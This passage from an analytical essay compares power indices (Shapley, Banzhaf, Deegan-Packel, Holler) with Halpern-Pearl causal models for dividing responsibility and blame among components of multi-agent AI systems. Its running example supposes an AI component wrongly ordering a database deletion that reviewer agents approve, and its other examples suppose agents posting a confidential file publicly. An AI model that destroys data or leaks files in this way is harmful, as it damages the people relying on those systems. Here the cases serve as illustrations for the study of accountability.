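| Banzhaf, normalised | 11/23 (0.478) | 3/23 (0.130) | 12/23 (0.522) |
| Deegan-Packel | 1/5 (0.200) | 1/5 (0.200) | 4/5 (0.800) |
| Holler | 1/13 (0.077) | 3/13 (0.231) | 12/13 (0.923) |

Component 1 has a large share under Shapley and Banzhaf because it needs no help. For the same reason, it has a smaller share under Deegan-Packel and Holler, which count only minimal coalitions. Anyone who joins component 1 is superfluous, so the coalition is no longer minimal. Of the 11 coalitions in which component 1 is critical, only {1} is minimal, whereas all three coalitions in which a given reviewer is critical are minimal. Counting only minimal coalitions therefore changes the ratio between component 1 and a reviewer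 from 11 to 3 into 1 to 3. The Deegan-Packel index offsets this by giving members of smaller coalitions more, which happens to make the shares equal here.

The gap widens as the number of reviewers grows. Suppose eight reviewers, instead of four, all approve, and any three can still trigger the deletion. The reviewers now form 56 trios. Component 1's share falls to 1/3 under Shapley and 37/205 (0.18) under Banzhaf, still larger than any reviewer's. Under Deegan-Packel it falls to 1/57, a seventh of a reviewer's share, and under Holler to 1/169, one twenty-first of a reviewer's share, even though component 1 can still delete the database alone.

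The running case is equivalent to a weighted vote in which component 1 has three votes, each reviewer has one, and three votes are enough. *Complementary cooperation, minimal winning coalitions, and power indices* states that, in weighted votes, the Shapley and Banzhaf indices are locally monotone but the Deegan-Packel and Holler indices are not. Researchers disagree about whether this failure of monotonicity is a defect or reflects something about causation.

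### Should the shares add up?

An axiom is a condition that an index must satisfy in every case, and a characterisation theorem shows that only one index satisfies a given set of axioms. These theorems let people argue about general conditions instead of whether a share of 3/5 or 1/13 looks right. But most of the axioms come from work on dividing money or measuring voting power, so we need to check whether each one makes sense for responsibility.

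Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the value of the coalition of all components, which is one in a simple game. *The probability of satisfying axioms* (2025) points out that this condition lets us read the scores as an allocation. The Shapley, Deegan-Packel and Holler indices satisfy it, but the absolute Banzhaf index does not, because its scores add up to 23/16.

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) adopts efficiency as an axiom, so the members' shares of blame must sum to the group's total. That total need not be one, because it depends on how far the group could have lowered the probability of the outcome and at what cost. In the paper's example, a seven-member committee fails to pass a bill that everyone thinks should pass. Given one member's beliefs about how far social pressure could have swayed the votes, the committee's blameworthiness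 is 0.390, of which that member bears 0.073.

They apply efficiency only to the full group. Suppose 100 fishermen share a lake, all the fish will die if at least ten of them overfish, and everyone overfishes. A few fishermen who could not have saved the lake by themselves bear little blame as a group, even if all 100 together bear a great deal. The individual members' blame in a small group therefore need not add up to the group's blame.

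Friedenberg and Halpern discuss the objection that some collective blame can't be divided. In 1968 the philosopher David Cooper compared such blame to a delicious stew. The flavour comes from the way the ingredients combine, and no ingredient accounts for a definite portion of it.

Another objection is that people don't divide influence among themselves, since one person's influence over a result can increase without anyone else's decreasing. Machover, in *Notions of A Priori Voting Power*, distinguishes power as influence over an outcome from power as an expected share of a payoff. Felsenthal and Machover argue in their history that earlier researchers confused the two by treating influence as if members could transfer it to one another like money.

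This objection is sound for measuring influence, but dividing a bill requires efficiency. Someone who only wants to know how often a component changes the outcome can use the absolute Banzhaf index without normalizing its total of 23/16.

### Equal effects and no effect

Symmetry requires that two components get the same share if they have the same effect on every coalition. The null player axiom requires that a component get nothing if it never affects the outcome. Both conditions are reasonable for causal contribution, and all four indices satisfy them.

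The axioms are less reasonable for blame. Symmetry gives reviewers 2 and 3 equal shares even if reviewer 2 ignored a clear warning and reviewer 3 read a forged summary. Braham and van Hees give an example that bears on the null player axiom. Five voters have 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes, a harmful proposal needs 51 to pass, and the first three voters vote for it. The first two have 55 votes together, and neither can reach 51 with only the third voter's help, so the third voter's votes contributed nothing. Braham and van Hees point out that one could still blame the third voter, who foresaw the harm and made no difference only by luck.

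### Additivity and Young's way around it

Shapley's original proof also used additivity. If we add the values of two games coalition by coalition, each component's share in the combined game must be the sum of its shares in the two games. Adding two simple games can produce a value of 2, which a simple game doesn't allow, so Pradeep Dubey replaced additivity with the transfer axiom in 1975. We can combine two games on the same components into two new ones, one in which a coalition wins if it wins in either original game and one in which it must win in both. The axiom requires each component's shares in the new games to have the same sum as its shares in the original games.

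In one system, only component 1 can delete the database, and its Shapley share is 1. In another, only three reviewers acting together can delete it, and component 1's share is 0. Its share is 3/5 in the running case, where either route is enough, and 2/5 in a system that needs both routes at once. Both pairs of shares sum to 1. The absolute Banzhaf index also gives equal sums, with 11/16 when either route is enough and 5/16 when both are needed. The normalised version does not, because 11/23 + 5/17 is about 0.77 instead of 1.

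Dubey proved that the Shapley-Shubik index is the only one that satisfies transfer, efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom. In 1979, he and Shapley showed that the absolute Banzhaf index is the only one that satisfies the same axioms when efficiency is changed to require that the scores add up to the total number of critical positions divided by $2^{n-1}$, instead of to one. In the running case, this sum is 23/16.

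Braham and van Hees object that additivity has no clear meaning for a single event. Combining two games produces a different causal structure, and they see no reason why causal contributions in it should be a function of those in the original games. They use the same argument to dismiss the complaint that the normalised Banzhaf index, which they favour, violates transfer. The running case supports them, because only one deletion happened and it is hard to see why a hypothetical system that needs both routes should constrain the shares in the system that failed.

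Additivity makes more sense when there are several losses. If an incident destroys a database worth $80,000 and leaks data at a cost of $20,000, a component's bill for both losses together should equal the sum of its bills for each. Otherwise, the amount it owes would depend on whether the accountant calculates the losses together or separately.

The Shapley value can be derived without additivity. H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that it is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity. Strong monotonicity means that if a player adds at least as much to every coalition in one game as in another, its share in the first game must be at least as large. A player's share can therefore depend only on what it adds to each coalition. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) notes that this weaker condition, called marginality, can replace strong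 monotonicity in the proof.

Pintér (2008), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, shows how three such modest conditions can fix the shares exactly. His example has three players, whom we can think of as agents that cause damage. None does any damage alone. Agents 1 and 2 together cause 3 units, agents 1 and 3 cause 1, agents 2 and 3 cause 2, and all three cause 3. To find agent 2's share, we change the game twice:

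1. Let agents 1 and 3 cause 2 units, and all three cause 4. Agent 2 still adds the same amount to every coalition, so its share can't change. Agents 1 and 2 are now interchangeable.
2. Then let agents 1 and 2 cause 2 units, and all three cause 3. Agent 3 adds the same amount to every coalition as it did after step 1, so its share can't change either. All three agents are now interchangeable.

In the final game, efficiency and symmetry give each agent 1 unit. Agent 3 therefore also gets 1 of the 4 units after step 1, which leaves 1.5 each for agents 1 and 2. Step 1 did not affect agent 2's share, so agent 2's Shapley value in the original game is 1.5 units.

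Pintér proves that Young's theorem holds for all games, and also for monotone games, where adding members never lowers a coalition's value. It does not hold if we consider only simple games. Giving every component $1/n$ regardless of what it did satisfies all three axioms for simple games, even though a tool that merely logged the deletion would get a share. Relying on Young's theorem therefore makes sense only if the rule should also cover graded harms, such as probabilities or sums of money. That is a natural requirement for incidents involving AI agents, because reruns usually produce probabilities.

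Friedenberg and Halpern also defend the three axioms in terms of blame. They argue that if someone contributes more to the blameworthiness of every group in one scenario than in another, that person should bear more blame in the first. Their argument doesn't use additivity, so it meets Braham and van Hees's objection, although they were not replying to it.

It does still compare different causal structures. Suppose that component 1 can't delete the database itself, and instead acts as a backup for reviewer 2. The system treats an approval from either of them as one vote, and it needs three votes. Reviewer 2 makes a difference to exactly the same coalitions as in the running case: it must join two other reviewers, with component 1 absent. These are its scores:

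| Index | Reviewer 2 in the running case | Reviewer 2 with component 1 as its backup |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| Banzhaf, absolute | 3/16 | 3/16 |
| Banzhaf, normalised | 3/23 | 1/9 |
| Deegan-Packel | 1/5 | 1/7 |
| Holler | 3/13 | 1/7 |

Only the first two scores stay the same, so normalising the Banzhaf index achieves efficiency but loses strong monotonicity. If reviewer 2's responsibility should stay the same when another component's role changes but reviewer 2's own effects don't, and the shares must add up to one, the Shapley value is the natural choice. Someone who thinks of a share as relative to what everyone else did may reasonably think reviewer 2's responsibility should change.

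### A survey of the axioms

*Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, August 2026) compares indices for a related purpose, explaining an AI system's output by scoring its inputs. The survey covers leave-one-out, Shapley, absolute Banzhaf and the Owen value. The Owen value adapts the Shapley value to grouped components by dividing the total first among the groups and then within each group.

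They add two conditions to the usual ones. Success requires at least one component to get a nonzero score unless every coalition has a value of zero. Counterfactuality requires a component's score to be positive if adding it last raises the outcome, negative if adding it last lowers the outcome, and zero if adding it last doesn't change the outcome.

| Index | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player | Success | Counterfactuality |
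|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | no | yes | yes | if strictly monotone | yes |
| Shapley | yes | yes | yes | if monotone | if strictly monotone |
| Banzhaf, absolute | no | yes | yes | if monotone | if strictly monotone |
| Owen | yes | no | yes | if monotone | if strictly monotone |

A game is strictly monotone if every added member raises the coalition's value. All four measures also satisfy anonymity, meaning that renaming the components does not change their scores. Only leave-one-out satisfies a stricter version of counterfactuality, which requires the score to equal the leave-one-out effect. The survey's results are the same when whole groups count as single players.

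Counterfactuality is a poor condition for apportioning harm because it amounts to the but-for test. In the running case, removing any one component changes nothing, so the condition would make every score zero. Strict monotonicity can't solve this problem, because a yes-or-no harm with two or more components can't increase with each addition.

The Owen value helps when several reviewers may really be one, as with the four in the running case that share a model. If those four form one group and component 1 forms another, either group is enough for the deletion, so component 1 gets 1/2 and the reviewers split the other 1/2, getting 1/8 each. But the Owen value violates symmetry. If only some of the reviewers shared a model, reviewers with identical effects could get different shares.

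Naudot and colleagues use a three-player game to show that the Banzhaf index can violate success. Any one or two players produce a value of 1, but all three produce 0, so the game is not monotone. Each player adds 1 when it acts alone, subtracts 1 when it joins both of the others, and changes nothing when it joins just one. Every player's Banzhaf score is therefore zero.

The Shapley values are also zero in this example, so it doesn't count against Banzhaf in particular. With all three players present there is no harm to divide. The two indices differ in another game, where three agents each flip the same safety switch, which starts on and causing harm requires it to end up off. An odd number of flips leaves it off, so there is a harm after all three have acted. An agent adds 1 when it acts alone or joins both of the others, and subtracts 1 when it joins only one of them. The Banzhaf scores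 are all zero again, but the Shapley value gives each agent a third. Because the Shapley value is efficient, it can never give everyone zero when all the components together have caused a harm.

The survey also includes indices that score the number of components, regardless of which ones they are. These indices can't apportion responsibility, but they can be informative about a design. In the running case, 1/5 of one-component coalitions win, as do 2/5 of two-component coalitions and all coalitions of three or more. A third error therefore does more damage on average than the first or second.

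### The axioms behind the minimal-coalition indices

*Dimensions of Power* leaves out Deegan-Packel and Holler. Both satisfy efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom in simple games, as Shapley does. *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* (Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick, 2021) identifies minimal monotonicity as the property that sets them apart from Shapley. Under this axiom, if a component's minimal winning coalitions in one game include all those it has in another, its score in the first game must be at least as high. If its minimal winning coalitions are the same in both games, its scores must be equal.

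Minimal monotonicity has some appeal for apportioning responsibility. Component 1 has the same minimal coalition, {1}, whether or not the reviewers can also delete the database. An index that satisfies minimal monotonicity therefore gives it the same score either way, much as a second assassin doesn't make the first less of a killer. The Shapley value of component 1, by contrast, falls from 1 to 3/5 when the reviewers can delete the database too.

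But the axiom applies to scores before they are scaled into shares of a fixed total. After scaling, component 1's share falls from 1 to 1/5 under Deegan-Packel and to 1/13 under Holler, a much larger drop than under Shapley. The assassin argument therefore supports the unscaled scores but not the shares.

More than one index satisfies minimal monotonicity, symmetry and the null player axiom. Biradar and colleagues prove that the required total of the scores determines which one results. If the scores must add up to the number of memberships in minimal coalitions, divided by $2^{n-1}$, the only possibility is the unscaled Holler index. If they must add up to the number of minimal coalitions, divided by $2^{n-1}$, it is the unscaled Deegan-Packel index. In the running case these totals are 13/16 and 5/16. Biradar and colleagues concede that the total for Holler's index "is not intuitively obvious".

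The two totals assign responsibility differently when several components are jointly sufficient. Holler's total gives each member of a trio full credit, while Deegan and Packel's gives each a third. Holler's total resembles the rule that an injured passenger can recover the whole loss from either driver, and Deegan and Packel's resembles how the drivers then divide that loss between themselves.

The original proofs for the Deegan-Packel and Holler indices used a different axiom, mergeability, which describes how to combine separate routes to the same outcome. If no minimal coalition of one game contains or equals a minimal coalition of the other, the shares in the combined game must be a weighted average of the shares in the two games. Deegan and Packel weight each game by its number of minimal coalitions, and Holler and Packel weight it by the sum of those coalitions' sizes.

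The running case combines two such games. In one, only component 1 matters, and it gets everything. In the other, any three of the four reviewers are enough, and each reviewer gets a quarter. Deegan-Packel weights the two games 1 to 4, so component 1's share is 1/5. Holler weights them 1 to 12, so its share is 1/13.

The weights are hard to justify as a measure of responsibility. The reviewers' route counts four or twelve times as much as component 1's only because there are four ways to choose three reviewers out of four. If the system had required all four reviewers to approve, their route would have had a single minimal coalition. Component 1's share would then have been 1/2 under Deegan-Packel and 1/5 under Holler, even though it would have given the same order to delete the database.

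## Computing degrees of responsibility and blame from a causal model

The Shapley, Banzhaf, Deegan-Packel and Holler indices all use a list of winning coalitions, so the shares they assign depend on how many coalitions of each kind there are. Another measure, degree of responsibility, uses a causal model of the incident. It counts how many other things would have had to go differently before the harm depended on a given component. The fewer the changes, the greater that component's responsibility.

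### Variables, equations and interventions

A structural causal model consists of variables and of equations that fix the value of one variable from the values of others. For the running case, let $C$ be 1 if component 1 orders the deletion and 0 if it does not. Let $R_2$ to $R_5$ be 1 for each reviewer that approves, and let $D$ be 1 if the deletion happens. The main equation is:

$$D = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } C = 1 \text{ or } R_2 + R_3 + R_4 + R_5 \geq 3 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

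Exogenous variables stand for the background that the model takes as given, such as whatever led each component to act as it did. The equations determine all other variables, called endogenous, and only these can be causes. An investigator who treats component 1's permission to delete databases as background has therefore already ruled it out as a cause.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. If we set $C$ to 0, the four approvals remain and $D$ is still 1. The equals sign works in one direction only, like an assignment in a computer program, so if an engineer deletes the database by hand, that does not imply that component 1 ordered the deletion.

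The equations describe what would happen under every intervention, so they are the same whether or not an incident occurs. To judge what caused an incident, we also need the variables' actual values, which are all 1 in the running case.

### When an act counts as a cause

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual cause for such models in 2001. Under their definition, an act is a cause of a harm if it passes the but-for test under some setting of other variables (a contingency), meaning that the harm happens with the act and does not happen without it. If reviewers 4 and 5 had refused, the deletion would have depended on component 1's order, so that order is a cause. Reviewer 2's approval is also a cause, because the deletion would have depended on it if component 1 had behaved correctly and reviewer 5 had refused.

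Two further conditions keep the test from counting too many things as causes. First, the act must still produce the harm under the contingency, even if we return any of the variables on the path between act and harm to their actual values. Second, a cause must contain no unnecessary parts, so "component 1 ordered the deletion and wrote a log entry" is not a cause if the order alone is.

The original definition still counts some acts as causes when it should not. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, describes two gunmen, B and C, who could each kill a prisoner. B can shoot only if A loads his gun, while C loads his own. A loads B's gun but B never fires it, and C shoots the prisoner dead. The original definition makes A's loading a cause of the death, because the death would have depended on it if B had shot and C had not. By the same reasoning,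 voter e would be a cause in Felsenthal and Machover's committee, although e's vote could have mattered only if f had also voted in favour. In 2005 Halpern and Pearl tightened the definition to require that the act produce the harm even if we make only some of the contingency's changes, which excludes both the loader and voter e.

Halpern's 2015 modification is stricter and simpler. We may no longer change other variables to create a contingency, but may hold some of them at their actual values while we change the suspected cause, which can be a set of several acts. In the running case, no component is a cause on its own under this definition. The causes are the six sets that consist of component 1 and two reviewers, because changing the three acts in any one set would have saved the database. Each of the five components is part of a cause, and Halpern remarks that what we ordinarily call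 causes often correspond to such parts.

Another of Halpern's examples applies to agents that choose among more than two options. Candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. If we add a third candidate for whom nobody votes, B's two supporters are causes of A's victory under both earlier definitions, because if eight of A's voters had switched to the third candidate, one of B's supporters could have produced a tie by switching too. Under these definitions, an agent that voted against a harmful plan could be a cause of its adoption merely because the ballot included an option that nobody chose. Under the modified definition, B's supporters are not causes.

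### The degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned the original definition into a number. If an act is not a cause of the harm, its degree of responsibility is 0. Otherwise the degree is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the harm depends on the act. An act that passes the ordinary but-for test needs no changes, so its degree is 1.

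The measure distinguishes an 11–0 election victory from a 6–5 one. If the result is 11–0, five other voters must change sides before any one vote decides the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive, so those voters each have a degree of 1. The five voters on the losing side have a degree of 0.

In the running case, the deletion depends on component 1 once two reviewers refuse, so $k$ is 2 and component 1's degree of responsibility is 1/3. The deletion depends on reviewer 2 once component 1 behaves correctly and one other reviewer refuses, so reviewer 2's degree is also 1/3. All five components therefore get 1/3. If there were eight reviewers and any three could still trigger the deletion, all nine components would get 1/7, because component 1 and six reviewers would have to change to prevent the deletion.

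Chockler and Halpern point out that these degrees also measure fault tolerance. If no component has a high degree, the outcome does not depend on any single one. When the outcome is a harm, this robustness is undesirable. In the running case, a highest degree of 1/3 means that the deletion would still have happened if any two components had behaved correctly.

It may seem odd that the agent able to delete the database alone gets no more than a reviewer that needed two others. The reason is that the measure considers only the smallest number of changes, and not how many ways there are to make them. Halpern calls the definition "admittedly" naive and suggests several alternatives. They give these results in the running case:

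| Measure | Component 1 | Each reviewer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/(k+1)$ | 1/3 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| $1/2^k$ | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| One divided by one plus the total weight of the variables that must change (here 3 for component 1 and 1 for each reviewer) | 1/3 | 1/5 | 17/15 |
| Proportion of all possible changes to the others that make the harm depend on the component | 11/15 | 3/15 | 23/15 |

The weighted version separates component 1 from the reviewers, but somebody has to choose the weights. The proportion in the last row needs no weights, and it is almost the absolute Banzhaf index, which is 11/16 for component 1 and 3/16 for each reviewer. The denominators differ because Banzhaf's index also counts the case in which the other four components act as they actually did. A natural repair of the causal measure therefore gives almost the same result as a power index. Halpern mentions experiments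 by Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) which suggest that people's judgments also depend on how many ways there are to make an act decisive.

### Why the degrees do not add up to one

The degrees of responsibility sum to 5/3 in the running case, 11/6 after an 11–0 vote and 6 after a 6–5 vote. Each component's degree measures how close the harm came to depending on that component, and several components can have the same degree. One component's degree need not fall when another's rises.

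This suits the question of how responsible a single component was. In the 6–5 vote, each of the six voters in the majority could have changed the result, and it would be strange to call one of them only a sixth responsible because five others could have done the same.

The degree of responsibility is not suited to dividing a fixed sum. Suppose the deletion cost $90,000 and each of the five components has a degree of 1/3. If each component's operator paid that fraction of the loss, each would pay $30,000 and the victim would collect $150,000. Dividing each degree by the total of all five brings the payments down to $90,000, or $18,000 per operator. But each operator would also pay $18,000 if the deletion had required all five components to err, in which case every degree would be 1. Rescaling removes the difference between 1/3 and 1, which the measure was meant to capture. Anyone who splits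 a bill in proportion to the degrees needs a separate reason for doing so.

### The smallest set that would change the outcome

The number $k+1$ is also the size of a set containing the component and the $k$ others that must change with it. Biradar and colleagues use this to define the degree of responsibility without a full causal model. To explain a classifier's yes-or-no decision by its inputs, they give a set of inputs the value 1 if changing them could reverse the decision. For a harm, this amounts to listing the sets of components that could have prevented it, which game theorists call the dual game.

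A component's degree is then 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal set that contains it, or 0 if no minimal set does. As with winning coalitions, a set is minimal if every member is necessary.

Biradar and colleagues prove that this is the only index that satisfies five axioms:

- **Minimum size monotonicity:** the smaller the smallest minimal set containing a component, the higher its score, and equal sizes give equal scores.
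- **Unit efficiency:** a component that could change the outcome alone scores 1.
- **Symmetry** and **null feature:** essentially the symmetry and null player conditions that all four power indices satisfy.
- **Contraction:** if several components, none of them null, merge into one, its score is at most the sum of their separate scores. The two are equal if the merged components formed the smallest minimal set for each of them.

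The proof starts with the case where three components form the only minimal set. If they merge, the new component can change the outcome alone, so it scores 1. By contraction, the three separate scores must also sum to 1, and by symmetry each is 1/3. If there are other minimal sets, minimum size monotonicity lets us ignore all but the smallest one containing the component being scored.

That axiom is also the easiest to doubt. In one of the paper's examples, a bank's algorithm rejects a loan application. Changing any of four pairs of inputs could have reversed the decision: age and purpose, age and credit score, bank balance and credit score, or age and bank balance. All four inputs have a degree of responsibility of 0.5, even though age appears in three pairs and purpose in only one. Their Shapley values are 0.417 for age and 0.083 for purpose. The Deegan-Packel and Holler indices aggregate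 the same minimal sets but take into account how many of them contain each input.

On ordinary data the difference may be small. Biradar and colleagues computed the indices for 1,000 people in a census dataset, using a simple model that predicts income. The average cosine similarity between the degrees of responsibility and the Shapley values was 0.96, where 1 means that the scores are proportional. The similarity is only 0.71 in the running case, so the census result is not good evidence that the indices will nearly agree in a system with redundant reviewers.

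The theorem also assumes that the inputs do not cause one another. This assumption is convenient for a loan application, but agents react to each other's messages.

### The degree of blame

The degree of responsibility assumes that we know what happened and how the system works. A component may have known neither when it acted. Chockler and Halpern therefore define the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility that the component could expect to bear, given its beliefs before acting:

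$$\text{blame} = \sum_{s} \Pr(s) \times \text{responsibility in } s$$

Here $s$ ranges over the situations that the component considers possible. Each consists of a causal model and a set of background facts, because a component can be uncertain about either.

In Chockler and Halpern's example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, who dies. One rifle has a live bullet, the others have blanks, and none of the marksmen knows who has the live bullet. The marksman who fired it has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the other nine have 0. But each of them thought there was one chance in ten that his own shot would kill, so each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

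These degrees of blame add up to 1 only because the probabilities the marksmen assigned to having the live bullet add up to 1. If all ten had been certain that they had the live bullet, each would have a degree of blame of 1, for a total of 10. A marksman who fired the live bullet while certain that it was a blank has a degree of responsibility of 1 but a degree of blame of 0.

Suppose reviewer 2 in the running case approved because a falsified summary described the database as a disposable test copy. If it thought there was a 10% chance that the summary was wrong, and otherwise understood the situation correctly, its degree of blame is 1/10 × 1/3, or 1/30. If component 1 knew the facts, its degree of blame is the full 1/3, even though the two have the same degree of responsibility.

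Reviewer 2's degree of blame is also 1/3 if we use the beliefs it would have had after checking the database. Chockler and Halpern leave open which beliefs to use, noting that different legal theories have considered a person's actual beliefs before acting, the beliefs the person should have had, and the beliefs the person held afterwards. For AI components, the beliefs they should have had are probably the most practical standard, because we can apply it by judging what a competent reviewer would have concluded from the available information, without a theory of what a language model believes.

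The definition deliberately omits intentions and the alternatives open to the agent. Chockler and Halpern say that President Truman was without question partly responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Whether he acted wrongly depends on what else he could have done and what would have followed. A high degree of blame in this sense therefore does not by itself establish that an agent acted wrongly, though Friedenberg and Halpern do include the cost of acting differently when they measure a group's blameworthiness.

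### When one agent gets there first

So far, a list of coalitions could express almost everything in the causal model. The causal model has an advantage when one act pre-empts another. Suppose agent A posts a confidential file on a public website, and agent B posts the same file a moment later. B would have leaked the file even if A had not.

Each post was enough to leak the file, so the winning coalitions are {A}, {B} and {A, B}. All four indices give each agent a share of one half. The shares would be the same if both agents had posted the file at the same time, because the list of coalitions does not include the order of the posts.

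A causal model that contains only the two posts and the leak has the same defect, and gives each agent a degree of 1/2. To represent the order, we add a variable for each agent's actual exposure of the file. Let $A$ and $B$ be 1 if the agents post, let $E_A$ and $E_B$ be 1 if their posts expose a file that was still secret, and let $L$ be 1 if the file leaks:

$$E_A = A, \qquad E_B = B \times (1 - E_A), \qquad L = \max(E_A, E_B)$$

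B's post exposes the file only if A's post has not already exposed it. In the actual events, $A$, $B$, $E_A$ and $L$ are 1, and $E_B$ is 0.

Under the modified definition, we may hold $E_B$ at 0 while changing $A$ to 0. The file then stays secret, so A's post is a cause. B's post is not a cause, because A's post leaks the file whatever B does, even if we hold other variables at their actual values. The original definition gives the same result for B. To make B's post a cause, we would have to suppose that A had not posted, and B's post would then have to leak the file even with $E_B$ returned to its actual value of 0, which it would not do.

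Philosophers usually illustrate this with a story in which Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's rock arrives. Chockler and Halpern's treatment of it shows that we can be surer which event is the sole cause than what its degree of responsibility is. In our case, B's degree is 0 throughout. A's degree is 1 if we may hold both $B$ and $E_B$ at their actual values, since nothing else then has to change. But this requires imagining that A does not post, B does, and the file somehow stays secret. If we exclude this contingency as unreasonable, we must suppose instead that B does not post, and this one change lowers A's degree to 1/2.

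Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, also arrive at 1/2 for A's post. They adapt the measure to the modified definition by dividing one by the total number of acts in the cause and variables held fixed. Here the act is $A$ and the variable held fixed is $E_B$. In the running case nothing needs to be held fixed, so their method still gives each component 1/3.

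A degree of 1/2 reflects the presence of a backup, which is useful to know when redesigning the system. But it is a poor reason to charge A's operator for only half of the leak, since no other agent caused the rest. If we divide the bill in proportion to the degrees, A's operator pays all of it on either count.

B can still be to blame even though it did not cause the leak and its degree of responsibility is 0. Suppose that, when B posted the file, it thought there was a 10% chance that someone had already leaked it. In the other 90% of cases, the leak would have depended entirely on B, so its degree of blame is 0.9.

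### Choosing the variables

The verdict against A depends on including $E_B$ in the model. Halpern argues that in any case of pre-emption, some variable's value must depend on which act was the actual cause. In a shooting, it might be which side of the body the bullet entered. For the leak, it could be an access log showing that outsiders downloaded A's copy before B's appeared. Without such evidence, the investigator has no good reason to include the variable.

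The danger is that one can add such variables even when nothing supports them. Halpern gives an example in which lightning and a dropped match both strike a dry forest, and either would have been enough to burn it down. If we add a variable for "there was a match and no lightning", the lightning becomes the only cause and the match is not even part of one. The same manoeuvre works in the running case. With no contingency excluded, the degrees of responsibility are:

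| Variables in the model | Component 1 | Each reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The five acts and the deletion | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The same, and "three or more approvals caused the deletion without component 1" | 1 | 0 |
| The same as in the first row, and "component 1 caused the deletion with fewer than three approvals" | 0 | 1/2 |

All three models predict the same result for every combination of acts, so rerunning the system with different components replaced cannot show which model is right. Yet component 1's degree of responsibility ranges from 0 to 1 across them. Halpern considers this sensitivity a feature, because the variables in a model show which aspects of an event we care about. In a dispute over payment, however, the reviewers' operator would have good reason to favor the variable in the second row, and component 1's operator the one in the third. Both routes took effect at the same moment,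 so the evidence doesn't support adding either variable.

Halpern and Pearl introduced their definition in the conference version of *Causes and Explanations*, where they wrote that they had no general theory for choosing variables and hoped future research would provide one. In the full version, they concluded that the choice was ultimately subjective and depended partly on the model's purpose.

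Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, argue that once we have chosen the variables, the world determines which equations are correct, and experiments can in principle check them. In their example of a serious traffic accident, an engineer might blame the design of the road, an educator the driver's training, and a sociologist the pub nearby. All three can be right about what would have happened under each intervention and still name different causes, because they chose different variables.

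Some later versions of the definition also have the modeller rank contingencies by how normal they are, and consider only those at least as normal as what actually happened. "Normal" can mean frequent, customary or morally proper. This helps with omissions. If none of a hospital's 100 doctors treats a patient, we want to count the omission of the doctor assigned to the patient as a cause, but not those of the other 99. A system with many agents raises the same issue, since almost any of them might have stopped the deletion. But Halpern concedes that a modeller can defeat any claim of causation by ranking the relevant contingencies as less normal than the actual events.

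One way to limit this freedom is to derive the model from a document written before the incident. Alechina and colleagues show how to do this for team plans, which specify the tasks, the agent assigned to each, and the order in which they must happen. The plan determines the equations and the variables, which include whether each task's preconditions held and whether its agent intended to perform it. Many multi-agent systems have a written workflow that could serve the same purpose. However, equations derived from a team plan never use negation, so they cannot express the rule that B's post exposes the file only if A's has not. To represent that one agent acted first, an investigator would still have to add variables by hand and support them with evidence from the logs.

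## Whether minimal winning coalitions track causal relevance better

Halpern and Pearl's definition requires that a cause contain no unnecessary parts. The Deegan-Packel and Holler indices similarly count only coalitions in which every member is necessary. In the running case, they exclude the coalition {1, 2, 3}, because it deletes the database only through component 1's order and the two approvals add nothing. This similarity seems a good reason to use the indices for apportioning harm, though minimal coalitions might be good for identifying which components contributed to a harm and bad for measuring how much each contributed.

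### All four indices pick out the same components

Minimal coalitions have no advantage in picking out the contributors. In a simple game, a component that is critical in any winning coalition also belongs to a minimal one. This is Aziz's result about irrelevant components put the other way round, and the proof is short:

1. Suppose that component $i$ is critical in a winning coalition $S$.
2. Remove superfluous members from $S$ one at a time until every remaining member is critical. The remaining coalition, $T$, is a minimal winning coalition.
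3. If $T$ did not contain $i$, it would be part of $S$ without $i$, which is a losing coalition. But adding members to $T$ can never turn it into a losing coalition. So $T$ must contain $i$.

For example, we can remove reviewer 2 and then reviewer 3 from {1, 2, 3}, which leaves {1}. The converse holds because every member of a minimal winning coalition is critical in it.

The Shapley and Banzhaf indices give a component a positive share if and only if it is critical in at least one coalition. The Deegan-Packel and Holler indices require the component to belong to at least one minimal winning coalition. These conditions are equivalent, so all four indices give positive shares to the same components. Excluding bystanders is therefore no reason to prefer Holler's index to Shapley's or Banzhaf's.

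Including a bystander doesn't change the other shares either. Braham and van Hees imagine a child picking up twigs while the three walkers lift the tree off the jogger. Each walker is critical in two coalitions of walkers. If we list the child as a fourth component, each walker is critical in four, because each of those two coalitions can form with or without the child. The child is never critical, and the walkers still get a third each under all four indices.

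The restriction to minimal coalitions makes a difference only when a component matters in some coalitions and is superfluous in others. Reviewers 2 and 3 are superfluous in {1, 2, 3} but necessary in {2, 3, 4}. Holler's index excludes {1, 2, 3}, although component 1 is critical in it. The dispute is whether that coalition should count towards component 1's share.

### Strong and weak versions of the NESS test

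Braham and van Hees distinguish two versions of the NESS test. The strong version, which legal theorists generally use, requires every act in the sufficient set to be necessary. The weak version requires this only of the act being tested. By the proof above, both versions identify the same causes in a simple game. But if we count the sets in which an act passes the test and scale the counts to sum to one, the strong version gives Holler's index and the weak version gives the normalised Banzhaf index.

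Sufficient sets have to be counted because a single set can't show that one member contributed more than another. Suppose a proposal needs 51 votes and only two committee members support it, one with 35 votes and one with 20. Both are necessary, and Braham and van Hees deny that the member with 35 votes is more of a cause. In their view, one act contributes more than another only if it was necessary in more of the sufficient sets that occurred.

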